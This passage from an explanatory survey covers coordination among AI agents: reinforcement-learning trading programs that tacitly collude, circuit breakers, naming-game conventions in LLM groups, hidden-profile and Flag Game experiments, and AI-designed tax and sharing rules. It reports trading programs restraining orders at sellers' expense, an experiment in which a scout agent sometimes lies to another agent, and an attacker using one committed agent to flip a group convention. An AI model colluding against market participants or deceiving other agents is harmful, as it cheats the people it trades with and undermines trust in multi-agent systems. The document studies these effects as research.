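Similar programs can also distort prices without causing a crash. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated trading programs that have private information about an asset's value and use reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. The programs learned to hold back their orders and earned more than they would have under competition.

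A small example shows why restraint is profitable. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at 100 is worth 110, and each share that either of them buys raises the price by 1. Each trader's profit is the number of shares they buy times the difference between 110 and the final price.

| | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete, buying 3.33 units each | 106.67 | 11.1 |
| Both hold back, buying 2.5 units each | 105.00 | 12.5 |
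| One buys 3.75 units, the other 2.5 | 106.25 | 14.1 and 9.4 |

Both do better if they both hold back, but each can gain by buying more, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. When they hold back, the people who sell to them receive 105 instead of 106.67, and everyone else learns less from the price about what the share is worth.

Dou and colleagues find that programs can reach this result in two ways. One is a *price-trigger strategy*, which works like the punishments in the earlier pricing games. The programs cannot see each other's orders, but an unusually large price move suggests that one of them has traded too much, and they respond by trading aggressively for a while. This works only if other investors' random orders move the price fairly little. In the example, cheating raises the price by an extra 1.25, which is good evidence of cheating if random orders typically move the price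 by 0.1. If they typically move it by 5, the programs cannot detect the cheating, so the threat of punishment fails.

The other mechanism is a bias in learning, which can operate even in a noisy market. Suppose random orders push the price up by 4 just as a program buys. This costs the program 10 if it buys 2.5 units and 15 if it buys 3.75, so large orders produce more extreme results. After a bad result, the program lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and may stop trying them, as in the exploration failures of Q-learning. After a lucky result, it tries them again and corrects its estimate. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and programs that learn in this way all come to avoid large orders.

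In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling this collusion when there is no agreement, communication or intent. Brown is right that caution alone doesn't prove collusion. Even the competing traders in the example stop buying before the price reaches 110, because each knows that larger orders move the price against them. Only the additional restraint, from 3.33 units to 2.5, needs another explanation. Economists would call it tacit collusion if the threat of punishment sustained it, but the term fits less well if the restraint comes from the learning bias.

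As with pricing programs, a newcomer with better software could break up this restraint only if the restraint came from poor learning rather than a threat of retaliation. The evidence so far comes from simulations, and real firms may use more varied methods.

### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that pauses trading after a large price move. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of 1987, but the flash crash did not trigger them. The five-second pause in the E-mini came from a safeguard that applied only to the Chicago exchange. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and that trading restarted with an auction. This gave slower buyers time to enter the market before the next sale.

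The pause worked well because the fall was temporary and there were investors willing to buy at the lower price. It also stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, whereas when firms paused their own trading in individual shares, buyers withdrew while sell orders kept coming. In response, regulators introduced a coordinated five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, starting with the companies in the S&P 500.

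A pause would be less useful if many agents had sold because of a shared error. If they ran the same model on the same data five minutes later, they would probably reach the same decision. The pause would help only if people stepped in, new information arrived or differently designed traders had time to buy. A publicly known limit can also speed up a fall, since traders who expect a pause have a reason to sell before it begins. Circuit breakers also don't address timid trading, which makes prices move too little.

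Limiting the selling program itself would have addressed an earlier step in the flash crash. A program that slows down when the price falls sharply sends fewer orders into a market without buyers. But its owner may be left holding the assets in a real crisis, so firms may be reluctant to adopt such a limit unless their competitors do too.

### Stress tests with many agents

Hansen and Lee suggest stress tests designed for AI. A regulator could put the models that firms use into a simulated market, with their real instructions and risk limits, then introduce a shock and measure how many sell at once. Testing the models together matters because each of the ten funds in the earlier example would pass a test on its own.

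Such a test would need many runs, and a regulator would have to look at the worst results as well as the typical ones. Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets in which all traders behaved like the models that had been told when to herd. After 100 rounds in the slow-price version, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in three-quarters of the markets, but in the worst one it was off by 99.99. The typical error was smaller than with ordinary AI traders or people, but the average error was larger because wrong signals had started cascades in a few markets.

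The test would also need unfamiliar shocks, since the reversed colours exposed failures in Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 that the normal version had not. Even a good test could become outdated quickly, because firms change their models and prompts. Anyone simulating the market also has to guess how the remaining human traders would respond.

### Limits on relying on one model

Regulators could also limit how much of a market depends on a single model or supplier. This would reduce the damage if one model failed, but would only partly reduce correlated trading. Traders' average trade swings in ways that the share's value does not explain. By Ross and colleagues' figures, these swings would shrink by only about 30% if traders went from all using one model to using an unlimited number of similarly correlated ones. Simply requiring more suppliers may not help, because models from different companies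 were about as correlated as models from the same one.

Differences in data, time horizons and selling limits may therefore matter more than which model each firm uses. A pension fund that can wait ten years has a reason to buy when a fund facing withdrawals has to sell, even if both use the same model to value the shares. Regulators could ask firms to report these features alongside the model they use, and look for groups that would all have to sell after the same loss. Forcing firms to use different limits would be harder, because some would have to accept more risk than they wanted and others would have to sell sooner.

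## Groups of language models settling on one convention or answer

Agents that work together need shared conventions, such as one format for dates or one name for each file. Often any choice will do as long as everyone makes the same one, as with which side of the road to drive on. A group can reach a convention without anyone choosing it, and the result may differ from what its members would have picked.

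### The naming game

Researchers study how conventions form with the *naming game*, which they had tried on people and simple simulated agents before language models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it on groups made up of copies of one model:

1. A program draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. The names are single letters, in a new random order each time.
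3. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ.
4. Each agent learns what the other chose and remembers its last five meetings.
5. The program draws another pair.

The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a group. Agents earn points only for matching their current partner, so they have no incentive to coordinate the whole group.

Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters still settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so within about 15 rounds, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed in a similar number of rounds, but the number of meetings in a round is proportional to the size of the group.

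### A preference that single agents do not show

If the letters were interchangeable, groups would settle on each one equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with only two letters, Q and M, and 40 groups per model.

| Model | Agents' first choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
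| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from half. The split among Claude's 26 groups could also be chance, since 26 fair coin flips would come out at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The Llama results are far too uneven to be chance.

The preference comes from how agents react to what they remember. After one match, a Llama 3.1 agent repeats the name 99% of the time, and after one mismatch it switches to its partner's name 97% of the time. These rates are almost the same for both letters, but the letters diverge when the memories are more complicated. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M will play M next 85% of the time. If the letters are swapped, it plays Q only 45% of the time. Across the eight most likely memories, the chance of playing M is 56% by the third meeting. Agents then encounter M more often, match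 on it more often and repeat it.

A version of Llama 3.1 that was not trained to follow instructions also developed a preference by the second meeting, so this training is not the cause.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already settled on a letter and added *committed* agents, which always used the other letter. The table shows what share of the group had to be committed before everyone else switched.

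| Model | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |

In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q moved to M without any committed agents. In Llama 3 groups, one committed agent among 48 was enough to replace Q, so an attacker who controls a single agent might be able to change a weak convention. Most of these figures come from tests that gave the committed agents only 30 rounds, and smaller minorities might succeed with more time.

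### How the outcome changes with group size

In a follow-up by much the same team, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated groups too large to run on live models. For every possible memory of past meetings, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words. Each meeting has four possible results, so a memory of up to five meetings can take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 forms. The simulated agents then used these recorded probabilities to choose their words. In a check of 64 memories in the 2025 preprint, the recorded probabilities differed significantly from the model's live answers in four cases, about as many as chance would produce.

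One study tested Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 on 11 pairs of words that carry social meaning. Interaction in groups of 24 agents could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. Given "her" and "his", single agents on all four models started with nearly the same preference, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

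Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. The group size at which one word always won ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen with "Black" and "White"). The exceptions were large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young" or "less" and "more", which often failed to agree.

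Testing one agent can therefore give a wrong prediction of which word a group will choose. A Llama agent on its own prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favour "gay". Testing a single group size can also mislead. In groups of three GPT-4o agents, "White" wins four times in ten, which might suggest that both words have a fair chance, but in groups of 1,000 it never wins.

Tests on single agents could still be useful if they covered more than the first choice, since Flint and colleagues predicted how whole groups would behave from one model's responses to 1,365 different memories. But this method soon becomes impractical as memories get longer, because a memory that holds ten meetings can take about 1.4 million forms, even when agents choose between only two words.

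"Misalignment" in the paper's title means a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a conflict with human values. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. Mixed groups might behave differently.

### Why luck decides in small groups

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) explains the change with a simple model in which N agents choose between two words. Speakers slightly favour one word, by an amount h, and each listener moves a fraction α of the way towards the word it hears.

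One chance choice of word shifts the group's average opinion by roughly α/N. These shifts go in both directions and mostly cancel out, so it takes about (N/α)² meetings for luck alone to bring the group to agreement. The bias shifts the average by only about αh/N per meeting, but always in the same direction, so it needs about N/(αh) meetings. The bias is faster when N is larger than α/h. More precisely, the favoured word wins with probability

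$$P \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-Nh/\alpha}}$$

For example, if α = 0.5 and h = 0.01, a speaker with no opinion of its own says the favoured word 50.25% of the time. This bias is too small to detect reliably in 10,000 trials, yet the favoured word wins in 55% of groups of ten, 73% of groups of 50 and 98% of groups of 200. Even when researchers find no bias in single agents, those agents may have enough to decide the outcome in a large group.

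Tanaka saw this pattern in groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with eight agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

The formula fits Flint and colleagues' results only roughly. It predicts that Nh/α should rise 33-fold between groups of three and groups of 100, but their GPT-4o figures imply a rise of about tenfold. The formula also assumes a fixed bias, which can strengthen a preference but never reverse it. Flint and colleagues' own theory allows the bias to depend on memory. It describes an infinitely large group, where chance has no effect, and predicts whether a group that agrees on a word would return to it after a small disturbance. If the group would return to only one of the words, large groups settle on that word. If it would return to either, the outcome depends on the starting point. If it would return to neither, as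 for Llama with "less" and "more", the group stays mixed.

Group size may have a different effect when agents respond to the opinion of the whole group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents on three models. As the groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or became slightly stronger, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. An opinion that happens to start ahead may therefore be harder to overturn in a large group.

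### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may be repeating descriptions of such experiments from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice was best, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the simulation makes agreement trivial because its code limits an agent's options to the last name that matched.

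In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that different pairs first match on different names, so the group would never agree if every agent stuck to its first success, as the models recommend. When the team asked models how many opponents they faced, every answer was one, so the agents were probably not imitating what they had read about large groups. Memorised results also don't explain why a committed minority can overturn a settled convention, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon Q without outside pressure.

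The reply is convincing about which name wins, because the published theory gives every name an equal chance, but less convincing about why agents try to match at all. They may well have learned to do so from training data. This matters little for predicting what deployed agents will do, since they will have the same training, but more for anyone who uses the agents as stand-ins for people. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the influence of training data is a real problem for some games. In their informal tests of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, most models' responses cited published research as the basis for their choices.

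A bias shared through training is harder to rule out. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A from the start, and their groups settled on A too. Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested random six-character strings, chosen so that single agents had no initial preference, and groups still favoured one string over the other. A simple preference for familiar names can't explain that result. But the agents are copies of the same model, so they react to what is in their memory in the same biased way, and that bias presumably also comes from training.

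### When one answer is right

In the naming game, agents succeed by agreeing. But when a question has a right answer, agents may agree only because they copied one another, as in an information cascade.

Anthropic tested this with *hidden profiles*, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and the facts favouring the right one are scattered among the members. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All of them know the first candidate's three strengths, but each knows only a different one of the second candidate's four. Each agent therefore starts out seeing three strengths against one, although the second candidate has more in total. If even one agent withholds its fact, the second candidate can at best tie. If each agent shares its fact with probability 0.9, the group hears all four only 66% of the time.

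Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind about hiring, investments and property, with 400 episodes per model. After a discussion, most of the group voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other Claude models. A single coin toss for the whole group would have been right half the time. One agent with all the facts scored close to 100%, so the groups had trouble sharing and weighing the facts, not understanding them.

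People fail at this task too. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members with other facts either don't mention them or give way to the majority. Telling agents to trust one another more would be a risky remedy, because it would also help a dishonest agent. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

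Adding agents to a group can hurt its performance in two ways. First, if a task succeeds only when every agent acts correctly, each added agent is another chance of failure. In one such task in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), ten agents that were each right 96% of the time succeeded as a team in 69% of runs, close to the 66% expected if their errors were independent. Second, individual agents can become less accurate. In the same task, the accuracy of each Claude Opus 4.8 agent fell from 89% to 15% as the group grew. The effect was smaller in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), where each extra GPT-4.1 agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

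### The Flag Game

Extra members can also bring information that the group lacks. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studied how this benefit trades off against the harm. Its agents try to identify one of 28 national flags, but each sees only a rectangle covering a sixteenth of it. In the main version, one GPT-4o agent at a time tells another its guess and a one-sentence reason. Each agent remembers the last eight messages it received.

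The average share of agents with the right answer was highest in groups of 16. The table shows how the runs ended. It gives ranges because the results depend on how large a majority counts as a consensus and how large a camp counts towards a split.

| Agents | Agreed on the right flag | Agreed on a wrong flag | Split into camps | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% | 0–11% |
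| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% | 0–32% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% | 0–29% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% | 0–5% |

With about 40 runs at each size, the fall in correct agreement could be due to chance. The change in how groups fail is much clearer, with small groups often agreeing on a wrong answer and large ones splitting.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain this by what each agent sees. Yemen's flag has red, white and black stripes, and Austria's has red, white and red. An agent that sees black can rule out Austria, while one that sees only red and white may be confident the flag is Austria's. Agents with strong evidence mostly keep their answer, and uncertain ones copy what they hear. The confident agents act like the committed minority in the naming game, except that a large group usually has such a minority on each side.

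Suppose 20% of rectangles point firmly to the right country and 2% to a rival. The chance that a group of N agents includes someone with the right clue and nobody with the misleading one is

$$0.98^N - 0.78^N$$

This is 55% for four agents, 71% for 16 and 8% for 128. Small groups often lack the right clue, and large ones almost always have the misleading clue as well.

This explains the splits better than it explains the drop in average accuracy. In Pavlova and Tanaka's model, a larger group doesn't lower the average share of correct agents if the balance of right and misleading clues is fixed. The peak appears only when they average over the different balances in their runs, and then it comes at 32 agents rather than 16. They also chose some of the model's settings to match the results. The best group size will differ for other tasks, as Shaw also notes in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce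 Performance?*, a summary from the laboratory that ran the study.

A split can be safer than agreement on the wrong flag, because anyone who checks the agents' answers will notice that they disagree. Mistakes are easier to correct in small groups. Replacing an eighth of the agents' rectangles with a clear clue raised accuracy by 40 percentage points in groups of eight, but by about 17 in groups of 128.

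Changing a group's instructions or its mix of models could also raise accuracy. In groups of eight whose members could all see one another's guesses, stronger instructions to take those guesses seriously raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, accuracy was highest with moderately strong instructions, because very trusting agents passed on errors. Teams that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams using either model alone. GPT-4o's wrong guesses fitted the rectangle it had seen more often than GPT-5.4's did. GPT-5.4 was less inclined to copy others, and when its rectangle fitted several countries, it more often chose one that nobody had mentioned.

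### Building something together

Anthropic found a related trade-off when it asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents had a message forum and a shared store of code. To change the game, an agent submitted a proposal that the group could merge into the main version. Two proposals that alter the same file can conflict, and the number of pairs of agents whose proposals could conflict rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80.

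Agents on the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files and often interfered with one another's work. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 proposals, respectively, but completed few. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because the typical agent kept to files it had written almost alone. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work.

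Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Whichever model the agents used, the games were also bad, with confusing controls and a pace that didn't suit human players. A high merge rate therefore shows that agents didn't interfere with one another's work, but it doesn't measure the quality of what they built.

Large groups do better when the work is easy to divide. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, sharing tips on a forum. The group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately in assigned parts of the code. The comparison is skewed in the group's favor because it processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere. In the parts of the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient at finding flaws. Both methods found only 12 of the same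 flaws, so running both would find more than either alone.

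## Economic models built with AI as a cure for coordination failures

Agents often caused the coordination failures in the earlier cases, but some researchers hope that AI could also help cure such failures, including old ones among people and firms, by building better models of the economy. A better model should help if people do badly because nobody understands how the economy works, but it may not help if everyone understands the situation and still has no reason to act first.

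### What a perfect model could do about a bank run

Banks lend money for long periods but let depositors withdraw at any time. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this leaves a sound bank with two equilibria, one calm and one in which everyone panics. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through an example in which 100 people each deposit 1. The bank invests the money in projects that return 2 per unit if they run for two periods, but only 1 if the bank ends them after the first. After one period, 25 depositors will need their money, though nobody knows in advance which 25. The bank pays 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides what is left among those who wait.

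If only those 25 withdraw, the bank ends 32 projects to pay them. The other 68 grow to 136, and each of the 75 people who waited gets 1.81. That is more than the 1.28 paid for withdrawing early, so nobody who can wait gains by withdrawing. If all 100 rush to withdraw, the bank can raise only 100 and runs out of money after paying 78 people in full. A depositor who waits gets nothing, so joining the rush is the best response. The tipping point is 56.25%. If a depositor who can wait expects more than that share of depositors to withdraw, they do better to withdraw too.

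Depositors face a stag hunt in which leaving their money in the bank corresponds to hunting the stag. Diamond points out that a newspaper story about the bank's troubles could start a run even if many readers knew the story was wrong, because they might expect other readers to act on it.

A perfect model of this bank would include all these numbers and still not determine which outcome occurs, because both outcomes are consistent with them. The outcome depends on what depositors expect one another to do. A model could even cause a run by forecasting one, if enough depositors believed the forecast.

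Deposit insurance works by changing the payoffs. Suppose the government guarantees 1.81 to everyone who waits. Waiting is then better than withdrawing, no matter what the others do, so panic is no longer an equilibrium, and in this example the government never has to pay. Olin Business School's *Reflections on the Diamond-Dybvig Model of Bank Runs* describes this as restoring a unique equilibrium. Outside this example, insurance can encourage a bank to take excessive risks, because risky loans no longer scare depositors away, according to Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness*.

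A better model could still help people choose a rule. The bank could also prevent a run by refusing further withdrawals after the first 25, since everyone else would then be sure of getting 1.81 later. This works perfectly if exactly 25 people need their money early, but if 40 do, 15 of them can't withdraw it. Diamond and Dybvig found that deposit insurance can do better when the number is uncertain. An accurate forecast of how many people will need cash would make the withdrawal limit work better, but the bank would still need the limit to stop a run.

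### Forecasts, recommendations and new rules

A forecast alone helps most when the outcome doesn't depend on how people react to the forecast, as with the weather. A government or company with a good model can also use it to recommend an action to each person or to design new rules.

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1974 how recommendations can improve on what players would achieve alone. The usual illustration is a traffic light. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing, with these payoffs:

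| | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two drivers meet at an intersection. A driver who waits gets 0, a driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, and each loses 10 if they crash. Without a traffic light, two drivers who use the same strategy are in equilibrium when each goes with probability 1/11. They then crash in one meeting out of 121, both wait in 83% of meetings, and each gets 0 on average. A light that shows green to one driver at random and red to the other prevents crashes and raises each driver's average to 0.5. Both do best to obey it even without police, because a driver who sees red expects the other to go and a driver who sees green expects the other to stop.

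A mediator picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only that player's own action. This arrangement is what Aumann called a *correlated equilibrium* if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Copies of one language model could use these private instructions to choose different actions.

Recommendations fail when agents gain by disobeying them. No recommendation can get selfish players to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and it is similarly hard for a navigation app to get drivers to take a slower road. In the bank example, a recommendation to stay calm is worth following only for a depositor who expects at least 44 of the 100 to leave their money in.

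### How the AI Economist learned to set taxes

Designing new rules is the most ambitious use of a model, because the designer has to predict how people will behave under rules that nobody has tried. The best-known attempt is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Salesforce and Harvard. It simulates a small economy in which four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. Agents dislike work and value coins, though each additional coin matters less to them. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

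The planner and the agents all learn by trial and error, using neural networks:

1. The planner sets tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years.
2. The agents work and trade, and learn which actions give them the most utility after tax.
3. The planner sees trades and incomes, but not how skilled each agent is. It receives a score for social welfare.
4. After many simulated decades, both sides have adjusted to each other.

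Training is unstable because the agents and the planner are both learning. A good tax can look bad if the agents haven't yet adapted to it, and the agents can't adapt if the tax keeps changing. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the utility penalty for working gradually and added taxes later. They also began with highly random tax rates, so that the agents learned to respond to many taxes before the planner started to optimise.

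The benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best marginal tax rate at a given income:

$$\tau = \frac{1-G}{1-G+a\,e}$$

Here G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. a is larger when very high incomes are rarer. The *elasticity* e is the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra dollar. If G is 0 and a is 1.5, the top rate is 73% with an elasticity of 0.25 and 18% with an elasticity of 3.

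In a one-step economy that meets the assumptions of the Saez formula, the planner found nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the trading economy with four agents, it beat the formula by 8% on a measure that gives extra weight to the utility of low earners, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. These figures replace the 16% gain on equality multiplied by productivity reported in an earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020).

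Zheng and colleagues tried many values for the elasticity and gave the formula the one that worked best, about 3, which made the comparison fairer to the formula than using a standard estimate of about 0.87. They attribute much of the gap between the two values to trade between agents, which the formula ignores. When the tax on the most skilled builder rose, that builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorer agents who sold them earned less.

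High-earning agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting their work between years. The planner's highest rates applied to incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates from 160 to 510. An agent that earned 300 coins one year and nothing the next paid the high rates on 121 coins, while an agent that earned 150 in both years paid them on 222. Real taxpayers can also hide income or emigrate, which these agents could not do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's advantage depends on leaving out such responses and on the chosen measure of welfare.

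This experiment tested a trade-off between equality and output, not a coordination failure, and the same method could miss the risk of a bank run. If the simulated depositors happened to learn to leave their money in the bank, the planner would approve an ordinary deposit contract, although a run is also an equilibrium under that contract. Diamond and Dybvig stress the difference between rules that allow a good equilibrium and rules that allow only the good one. To tell them apart, a planner would have to rerun the simulation with many different starting expectations among its agents, including the expectation that others will panic.

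### A sharing rule that people voted for

The agents in the AI Economist resemble the self-interested calculators of economic theory. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested whether a designer needs something more like real people. In their game, four players each receive some coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. If the coins are split equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so the game is another prisoner's dilemma.

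Researchers at DeepMind recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. The researchers then used an AI system to search for the sharing rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. New groups of people tried the rule, and the researchers used those groups' choices to improve the imitation.

The AI's final rule won 66.2% of people's votes against equal shares. It won 60.8% against a rule that paid each player in proportion to the coins they contributed, and 54.5% against one that paid in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed. It was most similar to the last of these, but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had.

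Rewarding the fraction contributed helps poorer players, but it can discourage a rich one from contributing. Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and the other three with 2 each. If they all contribute everything, the fund grows from 16 to 25.6 coins and each gets 6.4, so the rich player would have done better to keep the 10 coins. When starting amounts were this unequal, the AI's rule had no reliable advantage over the simpler rule.

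Koster and colleagues also trained a designer on simulated players who only maximised their own return. When people tried both designs, 57.2% preferred the one from the designer trained on imitations of people. When players started with unequal amounts, the other design paid out mainly to the three poorer players, and the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all players started with the same amount, and their interests differed less, people had no clear preference.

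### Tax planners made from language models

Language models seem to offer realistic players without the need to record people first. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 copies of Llama 3.1 8B different occupations, skills and opinions based on American census data. Each agent chose how many hours to work, and another language model, prompted with its own past results, set taxes.

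The detailed results do not support the abstract's claim that the planner achieves better welfare than Saez's approach. With the seven American tax brackets, the planner improved on current US tax rates by 93%, while a search through small changes to the planner's taxes improved on the US rates by 114%. In a simpler version with three brackets, the Saez formula also did better than the planner, again starting from the planner's solution. The language model was thus useful for finding a good starting point, which ordinary optimisation then improved.

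The 93% gain is also weak evidence about real taxes. Karten and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the utility of each agent that was dissatisfied with its taxes. The penalty halved an agent's utility when its tax was one bracket away from the one it preferred. Removing such a penalty would by itself double utility, so much of the gain may come from satisfying opinions that the researchers had written into the prompts.

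A newer system, described in *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026), uses neural networks trained on data about real American households' spending and work from 2014 to 2018. The networks are connected to a standard model of firms, banks and government. For 2020 to 2024, the predicted and actual distributions of household consumption overlapped by 94.9%, but each prediction started from the household's own earlier spending, which made a high overlap easier to reach. Testing a new policy depends most on predicting how households will change their behavior, and the networks explained only about 22% of the variation in how households changed their spending and 11% of the variation in how they changed their working hours.

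The combined model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual figures, but it did not predict the fall in output in 2020. When Mi and colleagues added the drop in working hours as an input, the model reproduced the fall and much of the recovery.

They also let a language model test tax policies in the simulation before choosing one. This raised simulated GDP in 2025 by 8.9% compared with letting the language model choose directly. But they used the same simulation to test the policies and to score the result, so any error in it would favor the model that had tested policies there first. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, similarly judge a language model's policies by their effects in six economic simulators. They argue that reasonable-sounding policy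 advice isn't evidence that the policy would work. Simulated effects are better evidence, but only to the extent that the simulator resembles the real economy.

### Whether simulated people behave like people

The case for using language models as simulated people is strongest for new policies. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) argues that statistical models extrapolate poorly to unprecedented policies, while older agent simulations need experts to write every decision rule. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about how people think and can respond to a policy it has never seen.

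Some results are encouraging. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation in which language-model households reproduced patterns in the wider economy more realistically than households that followed fixed rules. It also covers a study in which tax evasion emerged without anyone programming it. Joon Sung Park and co-authors interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The resulting agents predicted each person's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

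Other results are less encouraging. James Bisbee and co-authors had ChatGPT answer a political survey while playing the roles of many Americans. The average answers were close to the real ones, but individual answers varied too little, and the same prompt gave different results three months later. Too little variety is a serious fault in a study of coordination because it can create herds that wouldn't form among people. In the road-choice experiment with traffic warnings, people spread across both roads while GPT agents crowded onto one.

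Survey answers also don't show whether agents can run an economy together. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model agents. The agents worked, shopped and talked, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The simulation tracked the movement of every rupee.

In some runs one tourist arrived every two hours, and in others six arrived every hour. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with more tourists, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each of those took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance, so wages made up 20% of revenue instead of 90%. At both arrival rates, the owners changed the prices of only about a dozen of the 3,981 items on sale, or 0.3%.

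The agents also kept most of the money they received directly. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, the agents still held 96.7% of it. They had spent 3% to 4%, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. Economists usually measure human spending over months, which explains some of the gap, but the agents' holdings had barely started to fall.

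Such a difference would mislead anyone who used the town to test a stimulus payment. Suppose everyone spends the same share of any extra income, and their spending becomes someone else's income. A gift of 100 then leads to about 4 of extra spending in total if that share is 4%, and about 54 if it is 35%.

The frozen prices are weaker evidence about how language models behave. The agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in a run of 28,000 actions, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their design made prices sticky. They did not test whether a reminder would have led owners to raise prices or wages. Replacing the Qwen model with a smaller OpenAI model changed every outcome they compared and lowered median wealth by 23%. A policy that works in such a town may therefore work only when a particular model simulates the townspeople.

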